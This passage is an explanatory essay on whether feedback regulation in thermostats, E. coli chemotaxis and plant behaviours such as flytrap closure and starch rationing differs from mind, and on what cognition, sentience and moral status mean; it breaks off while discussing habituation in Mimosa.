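# Regulation, complexity and moral status: plants, cells and simple feedback machines

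## What is being asked, and what do the terms mean?

A system regulates a quantity when it keeps that quantity near a particular value or brings it back after a disturbance. A household thermostat regulates air temperature by switching the heating on when the room cools below the value on the dial and off when the room has warmed up again. A swimming bacterium does something comparable with chemicals. It senses whether its surroundings are getting better or worse as it moves, and adjusts its swimming so that on average it travels toward nutrients and away from toxins, a behaviour that biologists call chemotaxis. A plant in dry soil slows its loss of water by narrowing the pores in its leaves, which let carbon dioxide in and water vapour out.

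People readily say that a thermostat "thinks" the room is too cold, a bacterium "likes" sugar or a plant "is thirsty". Nearly everyone treats the first as a figure of speech, but some biologists and philosophers mean the other two, or something close to them, literally. The dispute is over whether regulation in such systems differs in kind from having a mind, and whether a system must reach some level of complexity before it has experiences or matters morally.

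### Cognition, experience and moral standing

Arguments about simple systems often mix three questions. The cognition question is whether the system is intelligent, or at least handles information in a way that counts as cognition. The experience question is whether the system feels or perceives anything. The moral question is whether the system matters for its own sake when people decide what to do.

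An organism can easily qualify as cognitive, because so much depends on the definition. The biologist Humberto Maturana defined a cognitive system as one that can act in ways relevant to its own maintenance, and he concluded that every living system is cognitive. On his account, a nervous system widens the range of an organism's cognition but does not create it. Thompson (2022) points out in *Could All Life Be Sentient?* that Maturana and his collaborator Francisco Varela did not mention sentience in their founding writings. Their definition therefore makes a bacterium cognitive without settling whether it has experiences.

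Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition spaces*, use an even looser definition. They treat cognition as a graded capacity to sense, process and act on information, and they place cells, brains, artificial agents and groups of humans working with AI on a common set of maps. They also describe the opposing view that cognition is a distinct kind of thing and requires a particular architecture, such as a nervous system or the ability to manipulate symbols. Defenders of that view worry that a permissive definition would include anything that responds to its surroundings. A thermostat, for example, senses, does minimal processing and acts.

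Whether something has experiences and whether it matters morally are also separate questions, though their answers may be linked. A philosopher may hold that an ancient tree matters morally although it feels nothing, or that a creature whose experiences were never pleasant or unpleasant would have no moral claim on anyone. An experiment on behaviour can provide direct evidence about whether a plant learns. Using that result to judge whether the plant feels requires a theory that connects learning to feeling, and using it to decide how people should treat the plant requires an ethical premise.

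### Feedback and set points

The *Introduction* to FBSwiki, the online companion to a control engineering textbook, defines feedback in the broadest engineering sense as two or more changing systems influencing each other. Its early examples include the thermostat, in which the room's temperature works the switch, the switch works the heater, and the heater changes the room's temperature. A feedback loop is an arrangement in which a system's output changes the input that controls it. In regulation, the change reduces a deviation, which engineers call negative feedback. Positive feedback enlarges the deviation, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl. A heater on a timer has no feedback because it runs for an hour each morning whether or not the house is cold.

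The set point is the value a regulator acts to maintain, such as the 20 degrees on a thermostat's dial. The regulator responds to the error, which is the difference between the actual value and the set point. Organisms have no dial, so biologists must infer a set point from what an organism's corrections tend to restore. When a bacterium swims toward nutrients, for example, the quantity that returns to a fixed value is the activity of its internal signalling system, not the level of nutrients around it.

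The idea that feedback might link machines to minds goes back at least to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), an early text of what became cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. They wanted to defend the concept of purpose, which many scientists distrusted because it seemed to require a future goal to cause present events. They proposed that an object behaves purposefully when an observer can interpret its behaviour as aiming at some final condition, and that its behaviour is "teleological" when its present distance from that condition controls what it does. Because that distance exists now, no cause has to come from the future. A torpedo that seeks its target meets both conditions, and by the same reasoning so does a thermostat with its heater. A clock's behaviour is not purposeful in this sense because, although someone designed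 it for a purpose, its movement tends toward no final condition.

Rosenblueth and colleagues concluded that one behavioural analysis applies to both machines and living organisms, however complex the behaviour. The claim is limited to behaviour, because their method considers only what goes into an object and what comes out, not its internal organisation. When they compared internal organisation, they found deep differences, such as the large protein molecules of organisms and the mostly metallic parts of machines. They also did not treat feedback as a mark of life. In their example, a frog striking at a fly gets no signal from the fly once the strike has begun, because nerve impulses travel too slowly to correct the movement. "Purpose" in this sense describes a relation between behaviour and a goal, so calling a system purposeful leaves open whether it feels anything.

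### Consciousness, sentience, moral status and interests

A system is conscious, or has experiences, if there is something it is like to be that system. Someone who smells coffee detects certain molecules in the air, and the coffee also smells a certain way to them. Regulation can occur without experience. In dreamless sleep, a person's body still adjusts its breathing rate to the level of carbon dioxide in the blood, but on the usual view the person experiences nothing.

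Sentience is narrower than consciousness. It is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, so a being could in principle be conscious without being sentient if it saw colours and heard sounds but found nothing pleasant or unpleasant. A dog that burns its paw pulls it away, which is a response to a stimulus, and also feels pain, which requires sentience. Nineteenth-century physiologists sometimes used "sentient" for anything responsive, and Thompson cites an 1883 textbook that refers to a stimulus acting on a "sentient surface". A leaf that reacts to drought is sentient by definition in that older sense, but its reaction alone does not establish whether it has experiences that feel good or bad.

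Moral status means counting morally for one's own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* defines it so that a dog has moral status if there is some moral reason to avoid its suffering for the dog's own sake, whatever the consequences for anyone else. A person who smashes a neighbour's thermostat wrongs the neighbour, not the thermostat. Immanuel Kant explained the wrongness of cruelty to animals in a similar way. He thought it might lead people to mistreat other humans, which gives a reason to be kind to animals without granting them any status of their own. The seriousness of a wrong is therefore a poor guide to the status of the thing damaged. Cutting down the only tree in a village square might be a grave wrong purely because of what the tree means to the villagers.

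Philosophers disagree about what moral status requires of others. For utilitarians, who judge actions by the total welfare they produce, a being has moral status if its welfare must be counted in that total. If welfare consists of pleasure and pain, a system that feels nothing has no welfare to count. Many non-utilitarians hold instead that there are reasons to act for the being's own sake, that these reasons can conflict with producing the best overall result, and that ignoring them wrongs the being. Some also allow that moral status comes in degrees, with adult humans at the top. Philosophers have raised the question of moral status for humans and animals, but also for trees, species, ecosystems and even mountains.

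An entity has interests, or a good of its own, if things can go better or worse for it, whether or not it cares. Water is good for a wilting plant in this sense. The word can mislead because people also "take an interest" in things, which requires a mind. A vaccination may be in a baby's interest although the baby takes no interest in it. Thermostats are a harder case. Clean electrical contacts help a thermostat work, but one can argue that they are good for the thermostat itself or only for the people who want a warm room. Some philosophers deny that anything without consciousness has interests. Others grant interests to plants, and perhaps to machines, but deny that such interests matter morally.

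### Four senses of complexity

"Complexity" has at least four meanings, and a system can be complex in one sense and simple in the others. So the common objection that thermostats are too simple to feel anything, though plausible, is ambiguous.

The plainest meaning of "complexity" is the number of parts. A bacterium contains millions of protein molecules, and a basic thermostat has perhaps a few dozen components.

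Complexity can also mean richness of behaviour, the range of things a system does in different circumstances. Rosenblueth and colleagues proposed ranking it by how much prediction the behaviour involves. An amoeba follows a source of stimulation without predicting where the source will go. A cat runs toward where the mouse is about to be, which they called first-order prediction. A person who throws a stone at a moving target has to predict the paths of both the target and the stone.

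Integration is the degree to which a system's parts depend on one another to do something they cannot do separately. A radio cut in half no longer plays, whereas a pile of sand cut in half becomes two smaller piles.

The last meaning is the kind of organisation, the pattern of relations that makes something the sort of system it is. Maturana and Varela distinguished organisation from structure, the particular components that realise the pattern at a given time. In Thompson's example, a cow's structure changes as she grows from a calf, but her organisation as a living thing persists. Maturana and Varela held that the organisation distinctive of life is autopoiesis, in which a system continually produces the components and boundary that make it up. A living cell is autopoietic, but a thermostat is not, because a factory makes its parts and a technician replaces them.

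A long chain of identical units shows how much the four can differ. Suppose a million units stand in a row and each copies the state of the unit to its left. The chain has far more parts than a thermostat, and far more units than the roundworm *C. elegans* has neurons (302), but it can only pass a signal from one end to the other after a delay. Its integration is low, because cutting it in the middle leaves each half passing signals as before. Its organisation is minimal, because it has no feedback or set point and does nothing to produce or repair its own units. Connecting the last unit back to the first would turn the chain into a loop in which a signal can circulate indefinitely. This would change its organisation but not its number of parts.

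There are other ways to divide the concept besides these four. Solé and colleagues place organisms and engineered living systems on three axes, for spatial, computational and developmental complexity, and stress that the positions are relative and have no units. Anyone who claims that experience begins at a certain level of complexity therefore needs to say which property has to reach that level. If only the number of parts mattered, the chain would be a better candidate for experience than the worm.

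### The possible answers

In 1892 the German zoologist Ernst Haeckel classified opinions about how widely feeling extends through nature, and three of the four positions below use his labels. The fourth, which philosophers call functionalism, does not fit his scheme because its test for feeling is neither being alive nor being an animal.

Panpsychism holds that experience is a basic and widespread feature of matter, so it sets no threshold for it. Haeckel, who favoured this view, took it to mean that all matter has feeling, including pleasure and pain.

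Biopsychism puts the threshold at life. Every organism feels, from bacteria upward, because feeling is part of what living things do.

Zoopsychism is the view that only some animals feel. Haeckel meant the "higher" animals, in which he thought feeling and will had become separate, with the fullest development in humans.

According to functionalism, the threshold for having experiences is the right functional organisation, whatever the system is made of. This would include a machine with that organisation and exclude an organism without it.

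Writers use these labels differently. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panpsychism*, the doctrine is about mind in general, and some panpsychists hold that mind is everywhere but consciousness is not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that thinkers differ over what "all things" covers, so a panpsychist need not believe that a thermostat, as a single object, has a point of view. Biopsychism has a weaker and a stronger version. Thompson's 2022 paper examines only the weaker one, that every organism is sentient, which leaves open whether machines are sentient. His *Biopsychism, Minimal Life, and Sentience* gives the stronger one, that all and only living systems are sentient, which excludes any machine that is not alive. He also uses "zoopsychism" more broadly than Haeckel did, for the view that animals are the only living things that feel, without specifying how many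 animals do.

The table applies each position to the three regulators, taking biopsychism in its stronger form.

| Position | Thermostat | Bacterium | Plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panpsychism | Experience in its matter; perhaps none in the device as a whole | Experience in its matter; perhaps in the whole cell | Experience in its matter; perhaps in the whole plant |
| Biopsychism | No experience | Experience | Experience |
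| Zoopsychism | No experience | No experience | No experience |
| Functionalism | Depends on which organisation the theory requires | Depends on the same | Depends on the same |

A functionalist and a zoopsychist can agree about every case that now exists, if only animal brains happen to have the required organisation. They would still disagree about why the thermostat feels nothing and whether some future machine could feel. All four positions answer the experience question, but each needs a further premise to answer the moral one. A biopsychist who thinks only intense suffering counts morally could disregard bacteria, while a zoopsychist who thinks having a good of one's own is enough for moral status could want to protect a forest for the sake of the trees.

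## How do thermostats, bacteria and plants regulate themselves?

Thermostats and swimming bacteria both regulate themselves through feedback, and almost the same math describes both. Plants also use feedback, but they combine it with triggers, clocks and alarm signals that work on other principles.

### The thermostat

A thermostat needs a sensor, a way to compare the reading with the set point, and a switch. In older models, a strip of two bonded metals does the first two jobs. The metals expand by different amounts as they warm, so the strip bends as the temperature changes. When the room cools enough, the strip touches a contact and closes the heater's circuit. Turning the dial moves the contact, which changes the temperature at which the strip touches it.

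*Towards a Generalized Theory of Observers* (Elshatlawy, Rickles and colleagues, 2025) describes a thermostat as a table with two internal states (ON and OFF) and two inputs (Cold and Hot). Cold leads to ON and Hot leads to OFF, whatever the previous state. The paper uses the thermostat to illustrate a "minimal observer", the simplest system that senses something, updates an internal state and acts to change what it senses next. This version of the thermostat has no memory, because its state depends only on the latest input.

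A thermostat with a single switching temperature of 20 degrees would soon wear out, because the smallest draught would turn the heater on and the first warm air would turn it off again. Manufacturers leave a gap between the temperatures that turn the heater on and off. The heater might come on at 19 degrees and go off at 21. Between those values, its state depends on which limit the room crossed last, so at 20 degrees it may be on or off. Engineers call this hysteresis, and it gives the thermostat a memory of one yes-or-no fact.

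### A worked example: heating a room

Suppose it is 10 degrees outside and a draughty room loses heat in proportion to how much warmer it is than the outdoors. Let T be the room's temperature, let u be the heating, and measure time in hours. Then

dT/dt = −(T − 10) + u

The left side is how fast the temperature changes. The first term on the right is the loss through walls and windows, and u is how many degrees per hour the heater would add if no heat escaped. At the target of 20 degrees, the room loses 10 degrees per hour, so it can stay there only if u is 10.

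An on-off thermostat never supplies a steady 10 units of heat. Suppose the heater gives 20 units when on and none when off, and switches at 19 and 21 degrees. The room then takes about 12 minutes to warm from 19 to 21 degrees and another 12 to cool back. Narrowing the gap to 19.9 and 20.1 degrees keeps the room closer to 20, but the heater then switches on or off every 72 seconds.

A heater with adjustable output can use a smoother method called proportional control, in which the heating is a fixed multiple of the error. Suppose the heating is u = 4(20 − T). A room that starts at 10 degrees gets 40 units of heating at first, and less as it warms. At 18 degrees the heater supplies 4 × 2 = 8 units and the room loses 18 − 10 = 8, so the temperature stops rising 2 degrees short of the target.

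The room settles below 20 degrees because proportional control supplies heat only while there is an error. At 20 degrees the error would be zero, so the heater would supply nothing and the room would start to cool. Multiplying the error by 9 instead of 4 brings the room to 19 degrees, and multiplying it by 99 brings it to 19.9, but no multiple brings it to 20. The remaining error also depends on the outdoor temperature. If that drops to 5 degrees, the room settles at 17 with the original multiple of 4.

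The remedy is to let the heating depend on the error's history as well as its present size. Add a quantity z that accumulates the error over time:

u = 4(20 − T) + z, where dz/dt = 20 − T

While the room is below 20 degrees, z grows and the heating grows with it. Above 20 degrees, z shrinks. Because z stays constant only when T is exactly 20, the room can settle only at that temperature. By then z has reached 10, which equals the heat the room loses, and the proportional term has fallen to zero. This is integral feedback, in which the correction accumulates for as long as an error lasts, so a steady error cannot persist.

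The controller has no outdoor thermometer and no figure for the insulation. If the outdoor temperature falls to 5, the room cools a little, the error accumulates, and z climbs until it reaches 15 and the room is back at 20. The guarantee has limits. If errors accumulate much faster than the room can respond, the temperature overshoots and swings before it settles. If the heater can supply no more than 8, the room stays at 18 while z keeps growing without effect.

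### How *E. coli* finds food

*Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium about two thousandths of a millimetre long, swims by rotating several corkscrew-shaped filaments, each driven by its own motor. When all the motors turn anticlockwise, the filaments form a bundle and push the cell forward in a "run" that lasts about a second. When one or more motors reverse, the bundle comes apart and the cell "tumbles" for a fraction of a second, then sets off in a new, largely random direction.

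The cell tumbles less often while conditions are improving. Runs that happen to lead toward higher concentrations of an attractant, such as certain sugars and amino acids, therefore last longer than runs that lead away. Over many runs the cell drifts toward the source, even though it cannot steer toward it.

The chain of events from food to motor is short:

1. Receptors in the cell's membrane work together with an enzyme called CheA. When the receptors are active, CheA attaches phosphate groups to a small protein, CheY.
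2. CheY with its phosphate drifts to the motors and makes them more likely to reverse, which causes a tumble.
3. An attractant that binds to the receptors makes them less active. CheA then supplies less phosphate to CheY, and the run continues.

With this chain alone, a cell surrounded by plenty of attractant would have inactive receptors all the time. It would hardly ever tumble, and a further rise in concentration would make no difference. *E. coli* avoids this through a slower process, methylation. The enzyme CheR attaches small chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors, and a second enzyme, CheB, removes them. The tags make receptors more active, which offsets the effect of the attractant. Hansen, Endres and Wingreen (2008), in *Chemotaxis in Escherichia coli*, call the result precise adaptation, meaning that in a constant environment, receptor activity returns to its level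 before the stimulus. Their model, in which each enzyme works on a neighbourhood of five to seven receptor pairs at a time, reproduces that return over several orders of magnitude of attractant concentration.

The idea of a fast process working against a slow one dates from the 1970s. *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria*, a review of the models, traces it to Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland, who proposed that one enzyme activity quickly raises the level of a controlling substance and another slowly lowers it. This explains why a response fades, but not why activity returns to exactly its old value, which could require a precise match between the two rates.

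Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler proposed an answer in 1997. Suppose CheR adds methyl groups at a constant rate r, and CheB removes them only from active receptors, at a rate kA, where A is the receptors' activity. The methylation level m then changes at the rate r − kA. Writing A0 for the ratio r/k turns this into

dm/dt = k(A0 − A)

Methylation stays constant only when A equals A0. The equation does not include the attractant concentration, so the resting activity is the same at every constant concentration, as long as the receptors have room for more methyl groups. Here m accumulates the error as z did in the heated room, with A0 in place of 20 degrees. In 2000 Tau-Mu Yi, Yun Huang, Melvin Simon and John Doyle identified the mechanism as integral feedback, and *A biomolecular proportional integral controller* uses this result as a starting point for designing other molecular circuits.

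For example, if activity equals methylation minus the attractant's effect, and A0 is 1, a cell at rest might have a methylation level of 3 and an attractant effect of 2. If the cell swims into richer surroundings and the effect jumps to 2.5, activity drops to 0.5 and the run lengthens. Methylation then rises, quickly at first and more slowly as the error shrinks, until it reaches 3.5 and activity is back at 1. A cell with more CheB would have a lower A0, because r/k would be smaller, but its activity would still return fully to that lower value. Complete adaptation therefore doesn't require a precise balance between the enzymes.

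Methylation lags behind changes in the surroundings, by seconds for small changes and longer for large ones, so it acts as a memory. The attractant bound to the receptors reflects the present concentration, while the methyl groups reflect the concentration a few moments earlier. Activity depends on the difference between the two. A cell this small could hardly measure a difference in concentration between its two ends, but it can respond to a change over time. According to *Autonomous and Assisted Control for Synthetic Microbiology*, the response depends on relative change, so a rise from 10 units to 11 has about the same effect as a rise from 100 to 110. Human senses of brightness and loudness work in a roughly similar way.

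The equation is an idealisation that real cells may only approximate. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare in nature, and that near-perfect adaptation may serve a cell just as well. The equation also assumes a constant environment, but a swimming cell's surroundings change as it moves. *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Dufour, Fu and colleagues, 2014) points out that each change of direction affects what the receptors meet next, and that this second feedback loop, through the environment, can keep the system away from its resting state. A cell climbing a steep gradient may not have time to adapt before the concentration rises again.

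### The Venus flytrap's counting

The Venus flytrap grows in poor soil and gets nutrients from insects. Its leaves end in traps with two hinged lobes, each with a few touch-sensitive hairs on the inside. Bending a hair produces an action potential, a brief all-or-nothing electrical pulse that spreads through the trap much as a pulse travels along a nerve. The trap stays open after one pulse, but if a second follows soon enough, the lobes close within a fraction of a second. *The Venus Flytrap Dionaea muscipula Counts Prey-Induced Action Potentials* (Böhm, Scherzer and colleagues, 2016) gives the time limit as 15 to 20 seconds in one place and about 30 seconds in another, so it is approximate.

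The researchers wanted to know what further pulses do once the trap has closed. They fixed electrodes to traps that had caught crickets and recorded an average of 63 pulses in the first hour, as the insects struggled against the hairs. They then imitated prey by stimulating hairs up to 60 times, at one-minute intervals, after the trap had shut. Four hours after the first stimulus, they measured the activity of selected genes.

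| Number of pulses | Effect in the trap |
|---|---|
| 1 | The trap stays open |
| 2 | The trap shuts, and genes in the pathway of the touch hormone jasmonate respond |
| 3 or more | Calcium rises in the gland cells |
| About 5 or more | Genes for digestive enzymes and nutrient uptake become clearly more active |
| 5 to 60 | The activity of a gene for a sodium channel rises by up to 60 times |

Two further experiments showed that the hormone jasmonate connects the pulses to digestion. When the team sprayed traps with a substance that blocks the hormone, even 60 pulses caused no significant change in the genes' activity, and the traps later reopened. When they sprayed the hormone's active form on open traps without touching any hairs, the traps slowly closed and began to secrete digestive fluid. According to Böhm and colleagues, digestion depends on repeated pulses because digestive enzymes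 contain a lot of nitrogen, which is scarce where the plant grows, and a long series of pulses is good evidence that the trap holds a live animal and not debris.

"Counting" describes how the effects depend on the pulses, and the plant needs no numbers to produce this pattern. *Biological computation* describes the trap as closing when accumulated electrical charge reaches a threshold. As a simplified picture, suppose that each pulse adds one unit of some substance, that half of the substance disappears every 20 seconds, and that the trap shuts at 1.5 units. Two pulses would then shut the trap only if they came within 20 seconds of each other. A leaking bucket with a float switch would behave the same way. The pulses also don't correspond neatly to touches. *A single touch can provide sufficient mechanical stimulation*, a later study of the sensory hairs, found that one touch can be enough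 to close a trap.

The trap's response takes a lot of energy and proceeds in stages as evidence of prey builds up, without a set point. It involves a kind of positive feedback, because the closed trap confines the insect, whose struggles cause more pulses and more digestion.

### Rationing starch until dawn

Plants need light to make sugar, so they cannot make it at night. *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small relative of mustard and a standard laboratory plant, stores part of each day's sugar in its leaves as starch and breaks it down after dark. The plant would starve before morning if it used the starch too fast, and would waste material that could have supported growth if it used it too slowly. It uses about 95 per cent of the starch by dawn, at a nearly constant rate through the night.

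Scialdone, Mugford and colleagues (2013) tested how the plant sets the rate at which it uses starch at night in *Arabidopsis plants perform arithmetic division to prevent starvation at night*. They grew plants in 12 hours of light and 12 of darkness, then on one day turned the lights off at the usual time or 4 hours late. Earlier work had tried darkness 4 hours early. In each case the plants used their starch at a different steady rate and had almost none left at the expected dawn. The same thing happened when the team dimmed the lights for a day, which halved the starch available at nightfall.

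These results follow if the rate of starch breakdown equals the remaining starch divided by the time left until dawn. Suppose a plant stores 8 units of starch an hour. After a normal 12-hour day, it has 96 units for 12 hours of darkness, so it uses 8 an hour. Halfway through the night, it has 48 units for the remaining 6 hours, so the rate is still 8 an hour and the starch declines in a straight line. If darkness comes after only 8 hours of light, the plant has 64 units for 16 hours and must use 4 an hour.

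The plant could apply the rule once, at nightfall, or continuously. To find out which, Scialdone and colleagues interrupted the night with five hours of light, which restored the starch to about its evening level with five hours of night left. In the example's terms, the plant now had 96 units for 5 hours and needed to break down about 19 per hour. The measured rate rose well above both its earlier value and the normal one, which suggests that the plant adjusts the rate throughout the night. That makes the process a feedback loop, in which the amount of starch controls the rate of breakdown and breakdown reduces the amount of starch.

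Chemical reactions can carry out a division without any symbols. In one of the two models in the paper, a molecule S, whose amount tracks the starch, sits on the surface of the starch grains and lets enzymes break them down. A molecule T, whose amount tracks the time until dawn, pulls S off the surface. More S speeds up the breakdown and more T slows it, and under suitable conditions the rate is proportional to S divided by T. In the other model, T rises as dawn approaches, and the rate depends on S multiplied by T. Both models fit the data equally well, but S and T are hypothetical, and nobody had identified either molecule when the paper appeared. *Regulatory principles and experimental approaches to the circadian control of starch turnover*, a later study, still describes the molecular mechanism as unknown.

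The team imposed an early night on six mutants, each lacking one protein involved in breaking down starch. Plants should break down starch 16/12, or about 1.33, times as fast in a normal 12-hour night as in a 16-hour one, after allowing for the amount of starch at nightfall. Five mutants were consistent with that figure. The sixth, which lacks an enzyme called PWD that attaches phosphate to starch, failed to adjust its rate, so PWD may be a point where the plant combines information about starch and time.

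The timing comes from the circadian clock, a set of interacting genes that cycles about once a day. This makes the system predictive, unlike the room's controller, but its prediction of dawn can be wrong. *Regulatory principles and experimental approaches to the circadian control of starch turnover* cites experiments with artificial days of various lengths, in which starch ran out about 24 hours after the last dawn, regardless of when the next dawn came. In mutants with a fast clock, starch runs out after about 21 hours. When darkness falls only 6 hours after dawn, the plant uses up its starch too quickly, but after several such days in a row it adjusts and can manage even a 4-hour day. *How plants manage food reserves at night* (Scialdone and Howard, 2015) reviews the models that try to explain these patterns and the questions they leave open.

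### Wound signals

When a caterpillar bites one leaf of a plant, other leaves start preparing chemical defences within minutes. Toyota, Spencer and colleagues identified part of the signal (*Glutamate triggers long-distance, calcium-based plant defense signaling*, 2018). Glutamate, an amino acid that carries messages between nerve cells in animals, also acts as a wound signal in plants. It opens channels that resemble the glutamate receptors in animal brains, calcium enters the cells, and a wave of raised calcium spreads to distant leaves.

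The team saw this by breeding plants with a protein that glows in the presence of calcium. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Blazes of light reveal how plants signal danger long distances* puts the wave's speed at about one millimetre per second, far slower than a nerve impulse. The signal reached other leaves in a couple of minutes, and defence hormone levels there rose a few minutes later.

*Wide-Field, Real-Time Imaging of Local and Systemic Wound Signals in Arabidopsis* (Uemura, Wang and colleagues, 2021), a methods paper from the same research group, describes the process step by step. After the team cut a leaf, glutamate outside the cells rose around the cut within 2 seconds, and calcium had risen in two other leaves by 80 seconds. Inside one of those leaves, the calcium signal moved at only 0.15 millimetres per second. Applying glutamate to a cut leaf also set off a calcium wave,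 but plants with mutations in two of the receptor-like genes could not transmit it. The glutamate spread along the veins of the damaged leaf, but the team did not detect it in the distant leaves.

Researchers disagree about how much the glutamate experiment shows. The team applied a 100 millimolar solution. *Membrane voltage as a dynamic platform for spatiotemporal signaling* objects that this is about a hundred times the concentration likely in the fluid between plant cells, and so questions how specific the effect is. *Breaking Bad News*, a review of wound responses, reports the team's own estimate of about 50 millimolar at the site of damage, where crushed cells spill their contents. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether to compare the dose with healthy tissue or with a fresh wound. Glutamate also does not seem to be sufficient by itself, because a mutant in *Glutathione triggers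 leaf-to-leaf, calcium-based plant defense signaling* had plenty of it but little of another small molecule, glutathione, and its defence signalling was weak.

The comparison with nerves has also become somewhat weaker. In a nerve, each stretch of membrane triggers the next, so the pulse renews itself as it travels. Researchers at the John Innes Centre, a British plant science institute, found evidence that glutamate released by a wound diffuses and flows through the plant's tissue, opening calcium channels as it passes. John Innes Centre's *The science of how plants register trauma catches a new wave* calls the calcium wave a passive "readout" of the moving glutamate. The underlying paper, *Diffusion and bulk flow of amino acids mediate calcium waves in plants*, reports that the wave disappeared in plants without one receptor-like channel, though there was still some rise in calcium right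 beside the wound. *The power of ionic movements in plants* notes that *Arabidopsis* also lacks the flytrap's all-or-nothing pulse, so electrical mechanisms differ even among plants.

In these experiments, the wound signal acts as a relay. It travels from the damaged part of the plant to another part and switches on defences there. A feedback loop would form only if those defences drove the caterpillar away and so reduced the damage.

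### The same equation in different materials

The same equations describe the room and the bacterium. Cold air outside lowers the room's temperature, and attractant lowers receptor activity. Each system adds up its error, the gap from its target, over time and uses the total to raise the temperature or activity until the gap is gone. The room does this with electronics and a heater and the bacterium with proteins and methyl groups, but the same explanation covers why the room reaches 20 degrees and why the bacterium resumes its normal tumbling. The starch rule is also feedback, but it uses the current amount of starch and a clock rather than an accumulated error. The flytrap and the wound signal are mostly not regulation in the sense of holding a quantity to a target.

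The number of feedback loops varies among these systems, but it does not separate organisms from machines. A simple thermostat has one loop. In *E. coli*, the methylation loop operates inside a larger loop that runs through the cell's movement. *Feedback Control Architecture and the Bacterial Chemotaxis Network* (Hamadeh, Roberts and colleagues, 2011) notes that most bacteria have several versions of the chemotaxis proteins and more complex pathways than *E. coli*. A plant manages starch, water, growth and defence at the same time. A large office building may have hundreds of control loops, more than *E. coli* uses for chemotaxis.

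The memories of these systems differ more in duration and physical form than in principle. A thermostat with a gap between its on and off temperatures stores one yes-or-no fact, and an integral controller stores a running total of past errors. Methylation in bacteria is also a running total, spread over thousands of receptors. The flytrap's first electrical pulse leaves a trace for up to half a minute, and the plant's clock keeps time through the night. None of these memories is by itself evidence of learning, which has to be tested in separate experiments.

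They differ more clearly in flexibility. The thermostat responds to one quantity in one way, and a person chooses its set point. *E. coli* controls only whether it tumbles, but it does so in response to many different chemicals. *Arabidopsis* copes with early nights, late nights and dim days, and can reset its timing after several short days. Engineers could build a controller that does as much, but they would have to design it to handle each of these changes.

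The largest practical difference is that a bacterium repairs its own control system, which no thermostat does. It makes its own CheR and CheB, replaces them as they break down, and copies the whole system when it divides. The equation for dm/dt doesn't include any of this, and it would be equally true of a machine that moved methyl groups with factory-made parts. Whether self-production makes a difference in kind therefore has to be argued on other grounds.

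The equations describe how temperature, methylation and starch change, and they are correct or incorrect whether or not the system feels anything. Elshatlawy and colleagues likewise hold that being a minimal observer, as they define it, does not entail consciousness. If integral feedback were enough for feeling, the controller in the heated room would feel something too. Someone who thinks the bacterium feels but the controller does not must therefore point to something besides the feedback, such as the cell's chemistry or the way it maintains itself, and explain why that should matter.

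## Can cells, plants and gene networks learn?

A swimming bacterium's methyl groups hold a record of the last few moments, but the cell always uses that record in the same way. In learning, experience changes how a system later responds to the same stimulus. Psychologists have long studied two simple kinds of learning in animals, habituation and associative learning. Some biologists now report one or both in plants, single cells and computer models of gene activity. The reports vary widely in quality, partly because other processes can produce changes that look like learning.

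### Habituation, association and their look-alikes

Habituation is a declining response to a repeated harmless stimulus. For example, someone who moves beside a railway soon stops noticing the trains. A decline doesn't count as habituation if it comes from fatigue, in which the muscles or other parts that produce the response run out of energy. It also doesn't count if it comes from sensory adaptation, in which the sensors become less sensitive, as when a smell fades for people who stay in the room.

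To test for fatigue, an experimenter presents a new stimulus. If it brings a full response, the parts that produce it still work. Sensory adaptation is harder to exclude, because the new stimulus may act on other sensors or more strongly on the same ones. The usual test is dishabituation, in which the experimenter presents the old stimulus again after the new one. If the response to the old stimulus has returned, sensory adaptation is an unlikely explanation, because the new stimulus gave the sensors no extra rest.

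In associative learning, a response changes because two stimuli, or an action and its result, are paired. Ivan Pavlov's dogs salivated at food from the start. After he had repeatedly sounded a metronome before feeding them, they salivated at the metronome alone. Psychologists call this classical conditioning. Food is the unconditioned stimulus, which causes salivation without training, and the metronome is the conditioned stimulus, which causes it only after training. In operant learning, the pair is an animal's action and its result, as when a rat learns to press a lever because food follows.

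The main effect that can be mistaken for associative learning is sensitisation, in which a strong stimulus makes an organism more responsive in general. A dog that has just had several electric shocks may flinch at any sound, even one that never came before a shock. Experimenters therefore need a second group that receives just as many cues and shocks, but at separate times. If both groups come to respond equally to the cue, the pairing made no difference.

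*Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms* recreated a historic flatworm experiment using this control. The worms had two sessions to get used to a light, then five in which the light ended with an electric shock. They did not develop a conditioned response to the light. Reports of conditioning can therefore fail to replicate even in animals with nervous systems, though one failed experiment does not show that an organism cannot learn at all.

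### Leaf-folding in *Mimosa*

*Mimosa pudica*, the sensitive plant, folds its leaves within seconds of a touch or jolt. Folding may protect it from being eaten, but cuts photosynthesis by up to 40 per cent while the leaves stay closed. A plant that ignored harmless jolts would therefore gain energy. Comparative psychologists looked for habituation and conditioning in *Mimosa* decades ago. *Learning in Plants* (Abramson and Chicas-Mosier, 2016) reviews this early work.

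In *Experience teaches plants to learn faster and forget slower* (2014), Gagliano, Renton and colleagues dropped potted plants 15 centimetres down a steel rail onto foam. They trained 56 plants, half in dim light and half in brighter light. Each plant went through seven series of 60 drops in one day, with 5 or 10 seconds between drops. After each series the team measured how far three of the plant's leaves had reopened.

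The plants began to reopen their leaves after the first four to six drops, and later in the day the leaves stopped closing altogether. Plants in dim light changed faster and opened more fully, as one would expect if closed leaves were a greater disadvantage there. Sixteen other plants were dropped once in the morning and again eight hours later, and their response did not change.

To test for fatigue, Gagliano and colleagues shook the trained plants for five seconds at 250 turns a minute. The leaves folded, so the plants had not run out of energy. Ten minutes later the team dropped the plants again, and the leaves were open at the end of the series. The team calls the shaking a dishabituation test, but it mainly shows that the change was specific to drops. In a stricter test of dishabituation, the shaking should restore the response to the drops, at least briefly. The team would have missed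 a brief return early in the series because it measured the leaves only after the sixtieth drop. Sensory adaptation could also explain the folding, since sensors that had adapted to one size of jolt might still respond to a longer shake.

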